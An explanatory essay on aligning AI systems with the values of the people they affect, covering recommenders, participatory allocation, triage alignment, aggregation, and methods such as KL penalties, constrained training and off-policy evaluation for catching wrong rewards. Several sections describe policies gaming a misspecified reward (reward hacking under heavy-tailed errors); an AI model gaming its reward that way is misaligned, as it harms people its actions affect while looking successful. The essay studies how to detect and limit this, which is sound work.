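The paper found that companies usually tackle such problems in three steps. Someone notices a problem, such as clickbait. People label examples of it, and engineers train a classifier on the labels. The classifier is then used to change the ranking. This worked better against clickbait than hand-made measures alone, but it deals only with problems that designers notice, and one fix can cause another problem. Optimizing for time in the app instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. The paper therefore recommends involving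 users in the design and asking them for considered judgements. A platform could show people a summary of their past month and ask how well it matched their goals.

A list of "human values" may in practice reflect the values of whoever draws it up. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) combined several existing lists and then consulted about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and civil society organizations. That is a small and unusual group to speak for billions of users, and the paper does not present its list as universal. Its strongest argument for choosing values anyway is that a recommender needs some objective, so a company that declines to choose keeps whatever it already measures. Forbidding harm is not enough, because a rule against false news does not determine which true stories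 to show.

This reply counters the hope for a neutral recommender, but it does not settle conflicts between values. The paper leaves open whether a platform may, or even must, withhold dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder who wants to see them.

### Standards instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, even for a system that serves one person. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, adapt them to what is available, and change them over time. A preference is therefore evidence of what someone values, but satisfying it is not the goal in itself. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies a practical problem with RLHF and DPO, which train on a snapshot of preferences that does not update itself after deployment.

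The alternative is to align each system with standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which include respecting the user's autonomy and refusing to harm others. The people affected should negotiate these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF already works partly this way, because raters usually judge whether an output is good of its kind. Someone who compares two clips of a robot judges how well it does its task, not which clip they enjoy more.

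Narrow tasks are a large exception to this argument. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they often know how to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, so a single reward can represent their preferences reasonably well. Many operational decisions are narrow in this sense. But a task that is narrow for the customer can still have wide effects on others, as assigning a meal does for Dev.

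The parties may never agree on a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers can use standards people would hypothetically accept, that people can run separate systems where these hardly affect anyone else, and that a few rules are easier to agree on than a common scale for everyone's preferences. The last point is the most convincing. Couriers and customers might accept a rule that no courier waits more than an hour for work, even if they cannot agree how many minutes of waiting equal one euro. Separate systems would not help them, because an order that goes to Ben cannot also go to Dev. Someone would also have to work out which standards the parties would hypothetically accept, and if the platform does that alone, the couriers gain little.

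### The case for taking choices at face value

Preferences have the advantage of being the least paternalistic standard. The customer knows why she is in a hurry, pays the €2 and eats the meal. If the platform overrides her choice because customers like her tend to regret it, the platform is claiming to know her interests better than she does. It may also have an incentive to conclude that customers would, on reflection, prefer whatever is cheapest to provide.

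Critics can point to the inversion problem, since a button press may reflect impulse or a badly designed screen instead of a considered wish. A defender of preferences can answer that the customer should make the correction herself. The platform could show her the month's charges and let her switch the button off, so that she can reflect without anyone else deciding what she would conclude. This would not help someone whose wishes have adapted to poor options, such as a courier who no longer hopes for regular hours.

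For choices that affect only the chooser, this position is close to that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also hold that a good assistant respects autonomy. The two positions differ more when a choice affects others. John Stuart Mill's harm principle of 1859 allows interference with people's choices only to prevent harm to others, so it gives the customer no authority over Dev's income or a pedestrian's safety. Someone who still wants preferences to be the standard has to count everybody's preferences and find a way to combine them.

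### Letting models vote on food donations

Pittsburgh's 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to non-profit organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year building an allocation algorithm with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (a couple counted as one) and six donors.

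Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers fitted a simple model of each person's priorities to these answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten chose the learned model to represent them and five chose their own rules.

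For each donation, every model ranks all possible recipients. The *Borda rule* then combines the rankings. With $m$ recipients, each ranking gives $m-1$ points to the first recipient, $m-2$ to the second, and so on. The recipient with the most points comes first in the combined ranking.

The participants wanted unequal votes, and on average gave 46 percent of the voting power to the staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Because the groups differed in size, one employee's vote counted about five times as much as one recipient organisation's. This mattered because the staff put more weight on travel time than the other groups did. One volunteer trusted 412 Food Rescue less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

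The researchers tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least would have got about 20 percent of the donations, up from about 5 percent when dispatchers made the decisions. The median distance would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles, so a fairer distribution did not require longer trips in this case. But the researchers could not tell from past records whether organisations would have accepted the food or volunteers would have collected it.

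The study also found that how people were asked could change their answers. One staff member gave priority to poor neighbourhoods in her scoring rules but to travel time in her pairwise choices, because comparing pairs reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model based on her pairwise choices. Another participant chose his rules because he thought policy should follow from principles, although the learned model predicted his answers better (90 percent against 76).

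The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that they generally knew nothing about the delivery process and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The same county's screening tool for child-welfare calls, which scores families for the risk of maltreatment, had a similar gap. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the "external stakeholders" in an official evaluation included caseworkers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, but not the families.

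Lee and colleagues planned to deploy their system, but the tool that went live seems to be different. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of work with one of the researchers. The tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the rest, favouring those that are nearby or have not received a donation recently. The description mentions neither individual models nor voting. The tool leaves out local data on food insecurity because the data have geographical gaps. A dispatcher still makes each choice, so the ranking is advice rather than an operational decision.

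Ridge, writing for the operator in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that the number of donations to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest has doubled since the launch. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, because sites at the bottom in one period often move up in the next. Voting by learned models remains largely an idea. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests it as a way to govern systems built from many people's models, but does not implement it.

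### Kidney priorities from public comparisons

In a kidney exchange, a patient with a willing but incompatible donor swaps donors with other such patients. An algorithm finds the swaps, and sometimes several sets of swaps allow the same maximum number of transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break these ties.

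The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which characteristics should count. The most popular answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was either 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or was otherwise healthy. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these comparisons into a score for each patient.

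The young, healthy patient who rarely drank got a score of 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer got 0.236. These scores mean that the model expects about $1/(1+0.236)$, or 81 percent, of people to choose the first patient, not that people thought the first patient's life was worth four times as much. The gap in scores would be even larger if everyone thought the first patient had a very slightly better claim. Freedman and colleagues therefore also tried nearly equal scores in the same order, and the matches hardly changed, because the scores were used only to break ties.

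In five-year simulations, the algorithm matched about 62 percent of patients whether or not it used the scores. With the scores, it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. So a tie-break can greatly reduce some patients' chances even when it leaves the total number of matches unchanged.

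No exchange used these scores. Freedman and colleagues advise against applying them directly and say that patients, donors and medical staff should help set any real priorities. The people surveyed had no stake in the outcome, which may make them impartial, but they had no expert advice, for instance on the prognosis after skin cancer.

### Matching a medic's judgement

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) aims to align a system with a particular decision-maker instead of combining many people's views. Its In the Moment programme began with small military units that must decide which casualties to treat first. DARPA (2022) wanted a score for how closely an algorithm's decisions match a person's, which it hoped would predict whether users trust the algorithm. The programme focuses on cases where experts disagree, and DARPA (2025) said it still needed "to understand what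 to align to".

For *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues recruited 75 military participants, mostly combat medics, and analysed data from 64. They used a series of scenarios to measure how much each person favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, favoured members of their own unit, protected their own safety, and searched for more casualties instead of staying with current ones.

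The company Kitware built decision-makers that can imitate such a profile. Its paper *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the method: a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the target profile. Kitware adapts the language model by putting worked examples in its input, so the method needs no preference pairs.

Participants chose to delegate to the aligned system over an unaligned one 85 percent of the time. But when they rated their trust in each system separately, alignment and trust had a correlation of only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in ratings. The two results are compatible because people who consistently trust one system slightly more can still pick it in most forced choices. The participants' profiles also predicted how they treated casualties in a more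 realistic virtual-reality exercise.

These results concern medics' trust, not patients' survival or whether the medics' priorities are right. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example from a related triage system. A thief has more serious injuries than the person who tried to stop him, and the unaligned model treats the thief first. With the target set to high "moral desert", the model treats the other person first. Some medics might agree with that choice, but the thief's claim to treatment does not depend on which medic's profile the system uses.

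McVay and colleagues and Kitware both describe simulations, and neither reports use on real casualties. A second phase, which began in April 2025, adds cyber defence and aims to let people delegate operational decisions without supervising each one.

### What an average hides

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the usual argument for adding up preferences. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy the standard conditions for rational choice, that they share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's value for an outcome $x$ must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' values:

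$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a person who did not know whose place they would occupy should treat each place as equally likely.

Suppose the delivery platform is deciding whether to send mopeds down a narrow residential lane instead of the main road. The table shows how much each person gains or loses if the mopeds use the lane, on a scale we assume is comparable between people.

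| Group | People | Gain or loss per person | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 | +2 | Lane |
| Couriers | 30 | +1 | Lane |
| Residents of the lane | 10 | −10 | Main road |

The average is $(60 \times 2 + 30 \times 1 - 10 \times 10)/100 = +0.5$, so the platform uses the lane. Ninety people gain a little and ten lose a lot, but the average would be the same if all 100 people gained 0.5, so one cannot tell from the average alone that anyone was harmed.

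Pairwise comparisons lose even more information. If all 100 people choose between the two routes, 90 percent pick the lane. Suppose each resident loses 100 instead of 10. The average falls to −8.5, but the comparisons do not change, and a policy trained on them with DPO would still favour the lane. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling many people's comparisons in RLHF amounts to a Borda count, which uses the order of each person's preferences but not their strength.

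Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest other ways to combine judgements, such as choosing raters from the people most at risk, giving some parties a veto, or following whoever objects most strongly. The last rule would keep mopeds out of the lane, because no customer or courier would lose more than 2. But it would do the same if a single resident objected and a million customers benefited, and it rewards people for exaggerating. The platform could also limit the number of mopeds per hour, much as Kuaishou set a target share for content farms. Someone has to choose the limit, but the residents can at least see it and dispute it.

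### Limits that feedback cannot waive

The law protects some claims regardless of how many people share them. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms (with an exception for small firms) to explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have to change those factors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. They must also assess and reduce serious risks from their systems, including risks to children, public debate and mental health.

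The first two duties protect a user's ability to choose, while the duty to reduce risks also covers people who never use the platform. None of these duties sets a formula for ranking, and a recommender that doesn't use profiling may still promote whatever is most popular. The act's advertising rules are stricter. A platform may not use profiling to target advertisements at users it knows to be minors, or use sensitive data such as health or religion to target anyone. These bans apply even if an A/B test shows that teenagers click more on targeted advertisements.

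The act's rules on recommenders govern what a platform shows its users, so they could apply to the order a delivery app lists restaurants in, but not to the choice between Ben and Dev. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers automated systems that assign work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It forbids platforms from using these systems in ways that endanger workers' health or put undue pressure on them. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a courier's account, even if the courier's customer ratings are very low.

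## How can a wrong reward be found and its damage limited?

Legal limits protect people only if companies can tell when their models violate those limits. Since nobody reviews an operational decision before it takes effect, a safeguard has to prevent the bad action or keep the model from repeating it.

### What the KL penalty does not bound

The KL penalty keeps a new policy close to the reference model on average, and a rare action contributes little to an average. Suppose the reference model sends a van across a busy tram line in 0.1 percent of cases, and training raises this to 1 percent. The KL divergence is

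$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.014$$

nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is only 0.0014. The best policy under the RLHF objective makes this change if the reward model scores the crossing just 0.23 higher than the alternatives. A fleet that makes 10,000 such decisions a day would then cross the tram line 100 times instead of 10. The penalty depends only on probabilities, so a fatal turn costs no more than a harmless one.

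The problem is worse when reward errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. Suppose that once in 10,000 cases, the reference model takes an action whose reward is 100 too high. Raising this to once in 100 adds about 1 to the average reward and 0.036 nats to the KL divergence from the reference model. Now suppose another action's reward is 10,000 too high, and the reference model takes it once in 100 million cases. Raising this to once in 10,000 adds just as much reward but only 0.0008 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can gain unlimited measured reward with almost no KL divergence and no real benefit.

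They also prove that the penalty does allow good outcomes if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Two reward models for language seemed to have light tails, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent. A reward with an upper limit, such as a success label of 0 or 1, rules out the extreme case but not the tram-line example.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, not just in its choices. They also replace the KL divergence with the $\chi^2$ divergence, $\sum p^2/q - 1$, where $p$ is a probability under the new policy and $q$ under the old one. For the tram-line probabilities, the $\chi^2$ divergence is 0.081 and the KL divergence is 0.014. If the crossing had started at 0.001 percent, they would be 10 and 0.06, so the $\chi^2$ divergence penalises actions the old policy almost never took much more heavily.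 Penalising changes in the situations reached led to a higher true reward than the usual penalty in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, and in a test with a language model.

Engineers still have to decide how strong the penalty should be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a theoretical strength proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between measured and true reward under the reference policy. Calculating $r$ requires some measure of the true reward. Any penalty of this kind also preserves the old policy's faults. For example, if past dispatchers sent vans down a residential street, a model kept close to their choices keeps sending vans there.

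### Training with a limit on harm

Constrained training gives harm a measure of its own. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be a policy's average total reward, $J_c(\pi)$ its average total cost from safety violations, and $b$ the highest average cost that the engineers will accept. They want the highest $J_r$ for which $J_c \leq b$. The *Lagrangian* form turns this into a single objective:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big)$$

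The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm is penalized. Training raises it while the average cost exceeds the limit $b$ and lowers it otherwise. Engineers therefore choose how much harm to accept and don't have to guess the right penalty for a collision.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a robot in simulated homes. The costs covered five hazards: getting stuck in corners, hitting objects that had gone out of view, damaging fragile items, knocking down precariously placed things, and touching dangerous equipment. The limit was 20 percent of the cost reached by a policy trained only for task success.

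| Task | Trained for task success only | Fixed penalty for violations | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% success, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Compared with training for success only, total cost over the three tasks was 84 percent lower and success was slightly higher. The hazards in the training scenes were essential. When the team trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without them, the cost of finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9. The team also ran the method on a physical robot but did not publish its success rates.

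The limit applies only to the average. An average of 0.1 collisions per trip could mean one collision on every tenth trip or ten on every hundredth, and they could all happen on the same street. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) therefore trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. For example, a car that is 30 metres from a wall and needs 40 metres to stop can no longer avoid the wall by braking, even though it has not hit anything yet. The policy trains only on task reward in situations the network rates as safe, and only on getting back to safety in all others.

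In five simulated settings, ShieldVLA had lower safety-violation scores than SafeVLA. The paper reports an average reduction of 57 percent, but its published scores give 47 or 55 percent, depending on the averaging method. On the fetching task, the share of attempts that succeeded without any violation rose from 34 to 49 percent, so about half still failed or broke a safety rule.

Both methods train in simulation, partly because trial and error can do physical damage. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) emphasises this difference from text generation. *SafeDojo* (2026) goes further and trains a robot arm inside a model that generates video of what the arm's actions would do. In a simulated test, the arm succeeded without a collision in 53 percent of attempts, compared with 45 percent for SafeVLA. With obstacles in unfamiliar places, the two were practically tied, at 49.6 and 49.5 percent.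 A real arm achieved 70 percent in a small number of trials.

SafeDojo's predicted cost in training was 0.10, under the limit of 0.20. Yet in a further 11 percent of attempts in the first of these tests, the arm finished the task but hit something on the way. The paper cautions that meeting the training limit does not show that the robot meets the intended limit in use.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. That is partly true, but it is often easier to state an acceptable number of collisions than to say how many minutes a collision is worth. The more serious problem is that a cost function includes only the harms somebody listed, so SafeVLA's robot would receive no penalty for waking a child in the next room.

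### Estimating a new policy from old logs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records of an old one, so nobody has to try the new policy first. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. For $n$ separate decisions, the estimate is

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

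Suppose the old policy sent vans along the river road 1 percent of the time and the new one would do so 50 percent of the time. Each recorded river trip gets a weight of $0.5/0.01 = 50$, and each trip by the usual road gets about 0.5. The reward is 1 for an on-time delivery. In 1,000 trips, 792 of the 990 vans on the usual road arrived on time, as did 6 of the 10 on the river road. The estimate is

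$$\frac{792 \times 0.505 + 6 \times 50}{1000} \approx 0.70$$

If one more van on the river road had been on time, the estimate would have been 0.75. The estimate's standard error is about 12 percentage points because there were so few river trips. The weights multiply over a series of decisions, so three such choices in a row, each with a weight of 50, give a combined weight of 125,000.

A common remedy, described in *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021), is to cap the weights. A cap of 10 would cut the standard error to about 2.5 points, but the estimate would fall to 0.46, far below the 0.70 that the new policy would achieve if the recorded rates were typical.

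The method fails entirely for actions that the old policy never took. If no van ever used the river road, the logs contain no river trips to reweight, and the formula gives $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ whether river trips are always late or always on time. The true value could be anything from 0.40 to 0.90. If the firm used the same formula to estimate crashes, it would count none on the river road, however dangerous that road is.

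Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that existing methods can "fail catastrophically" when the logs lack some actions. They consider forbidding untried actions, keeping the whole policy close to what the logs cover, and predicting the missing rewards. The first two remedies give up possible improvements, and the third relies on guesses about the untried actions. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) offers a partial solution when the old policy chose different actions in nearly identical situations.

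Engineers can estimate other recorded measures, such as complaints or injuries, in the same way, and these estimates may reveal that a reward is wrong. The estimates miss harms that nobody recorded and any change in how people behave once the new policy is in use.

### Live tests and holdback groups

A live A/B test avoids the problem of untried actions by carrying them out. To find a wrong reward, the test must include *held-out measures*, which are measures that training did not try to improve. Kuaishou's satisfaction survey was only partly held out because it also supplied training labels. A held-out measure becomes less useful if a team repeatedly uses it to choose among versions, because the winner's score may be partly due to luck.

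Many harms appear too late for an ordinary test to detect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts, who said experiments usually last between three days and three months. A company can detect slower effects with a *holdback group*, a small, randomly chosen group of users from whom it withholds a change long after everyone else has received it.

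Facebook kept one such group on a news feed with fewer safeguards against low-quality posts, including clickbait. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. A one-month test would have favoured removing the safeguards. At YouTube, ranking "trashy" videos lower reduced watch time by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in the comparison group.

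Such reversals seem to be uncommon. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data. The workshop's participants thought that published work overstates the problem because reversals make interesting papers. But an effect like Facebook's might not appear within two months. The participants also considered reversals more likely for changes to content quality, where a reward based on engagement is especially likely to be wrong.

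During a long test, engineers have to maintain two versions and some users get the worse one for months. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) reports that WeChat's search service ran only two long experiments on single features during the study period. In one, the benefit rose sharply for two weeks and then settled slightly lower.

An A/B test can also miss harm to people outside both groups. If a delivery firm randomises by customer, vans serving both groups drive down the same residential streets, so the firm can't learn the effect on traffic by comparing customers. It could randomise by district instead, but it would still have to measure traffic or ask the residents.

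### Correcting a reward from marked behaviour

Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, let a user correct a reward by marking bad behaviour, in a method called ITERS:

1. The agent trains for a while on the existing reward.
2. A user sees the ten attempts that score highest, marks any unwanted stretch and gives a reason, such as too many orders in one week.
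3. A program creates 10,000 variations of each marked stretch, keeping the details that the user objected to and randomising the rest.
4. A network learns from these to predict how often the user would mark a given stretch, and the next round of training subtracts a penalty in proportion.

Showing the user the highest-scoring attempts makes sense, because a policy that exploits the reward will score well. In a simulated stock-ordering task, the reward left out delivery costs, and the user objected to more than five orders a week. After an average of 4.3 marks from the user, the policy matched one trained on the intended reward. A simulated driving task, in which the car changed lanes too often, took 123 marks because the fault could appear in many more ways.

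When the penalty was too weak, the fault remained. In one task, the strongest setting slowed learning, possibly because it also discouraged good actions. A program supplied all the marks, so the tests do not show how reliably people would spot the faults.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrects a reward using comparisons between the new policy's attempts and those of a trusted older policy. When a comparison contradicts the reward, training mainly lowers the score of the worse attempt instead of raising the score of the better one. This suits rewards that score some bad action too highly. In tests with simulated labels, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

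For a system already in use, either method takes reviewers' time and another round of training, and the harm continues until the new policy is ready. Both also depend on who reviews the outputs. A dispatcher may mark late deliveries but see nothing wrong with a route that keeps a whole street awake. The residents could report that problem only if the firm gave them a way to do so.

### Overrides, staged rollouts and fixed rules

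A human override can stop a bad action without retraining if someone notices in time. A car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to react. Paying people to watch also removes part of the saving from automation, and nobody can watch every choice a video recommender makes. For a recommender, an override usually means switching the whole system back to an older version. That prevents new harm but does not undo harm already done, just as X's users kept following the activists they had found through its algorithm.

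In a staged rollout, a company first gives the new policy a small share of decisions and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from common faults but delays full deployment. Rare faults can easily go undetected. If a policy causes an accident once in 100,000 decisions, a first stage of 10,000 decisions has a 90 percent chance of showing none. At ten million decisions a day, the same policy would cause about 100 accidents daily. Some harms also arise only at full scale, for example when the policy sends fifty vans down a quiet lane instead of one.

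Fixed rules outside the learned policy can block an action whatever its reward. *VLSA* (2025) argues for such rules on the grounds that reinforcement learning usually trades safety off against reward. Its system, AEGIS, adjusts a robot's movements to avoid collisions and requires no retraining. SafeDojo's developers, whose method competes with AEGIS, tested it in simulation. Adding AEGIS cut the share of attempts that finished the task but involved a collision from 13 to 4 percent. It also cut the share that finished safely from 39 to 28.5 percent, because the robot completed far fewer tasks. SafeDojo's developers also point out that such filters need precise geometry and camera calibration, which are hard to obtain outside a laboratory.

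A rule that checks one step at a time can also allow a series of safe steps that leads to a dead end. For example, a car may drive onto a level crossing while the lights are off and get stuck there because the road ahead is blocked. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) address this by estimating whether each of a robot's likely actions leaves a safe way to finish, and using that estimate to choose among them. In six simulated settings, this reduced safety costs by between 2 and 58 percent and kept task success within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. The program intervenes only when it receives a warning signal, so it misses any dead end that doesn't trigger one.

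Fixed rules can protect people who appear in no metric, because such rules work without measuring the harm. A delivery firm can keep its vans off a street when the school there lets out, even if it has no data on the children. Somebody has to tell the firm about the school first, and the rule will make some parcels late. It will also send the vans down another street, so the firm should ask the people who live there too.
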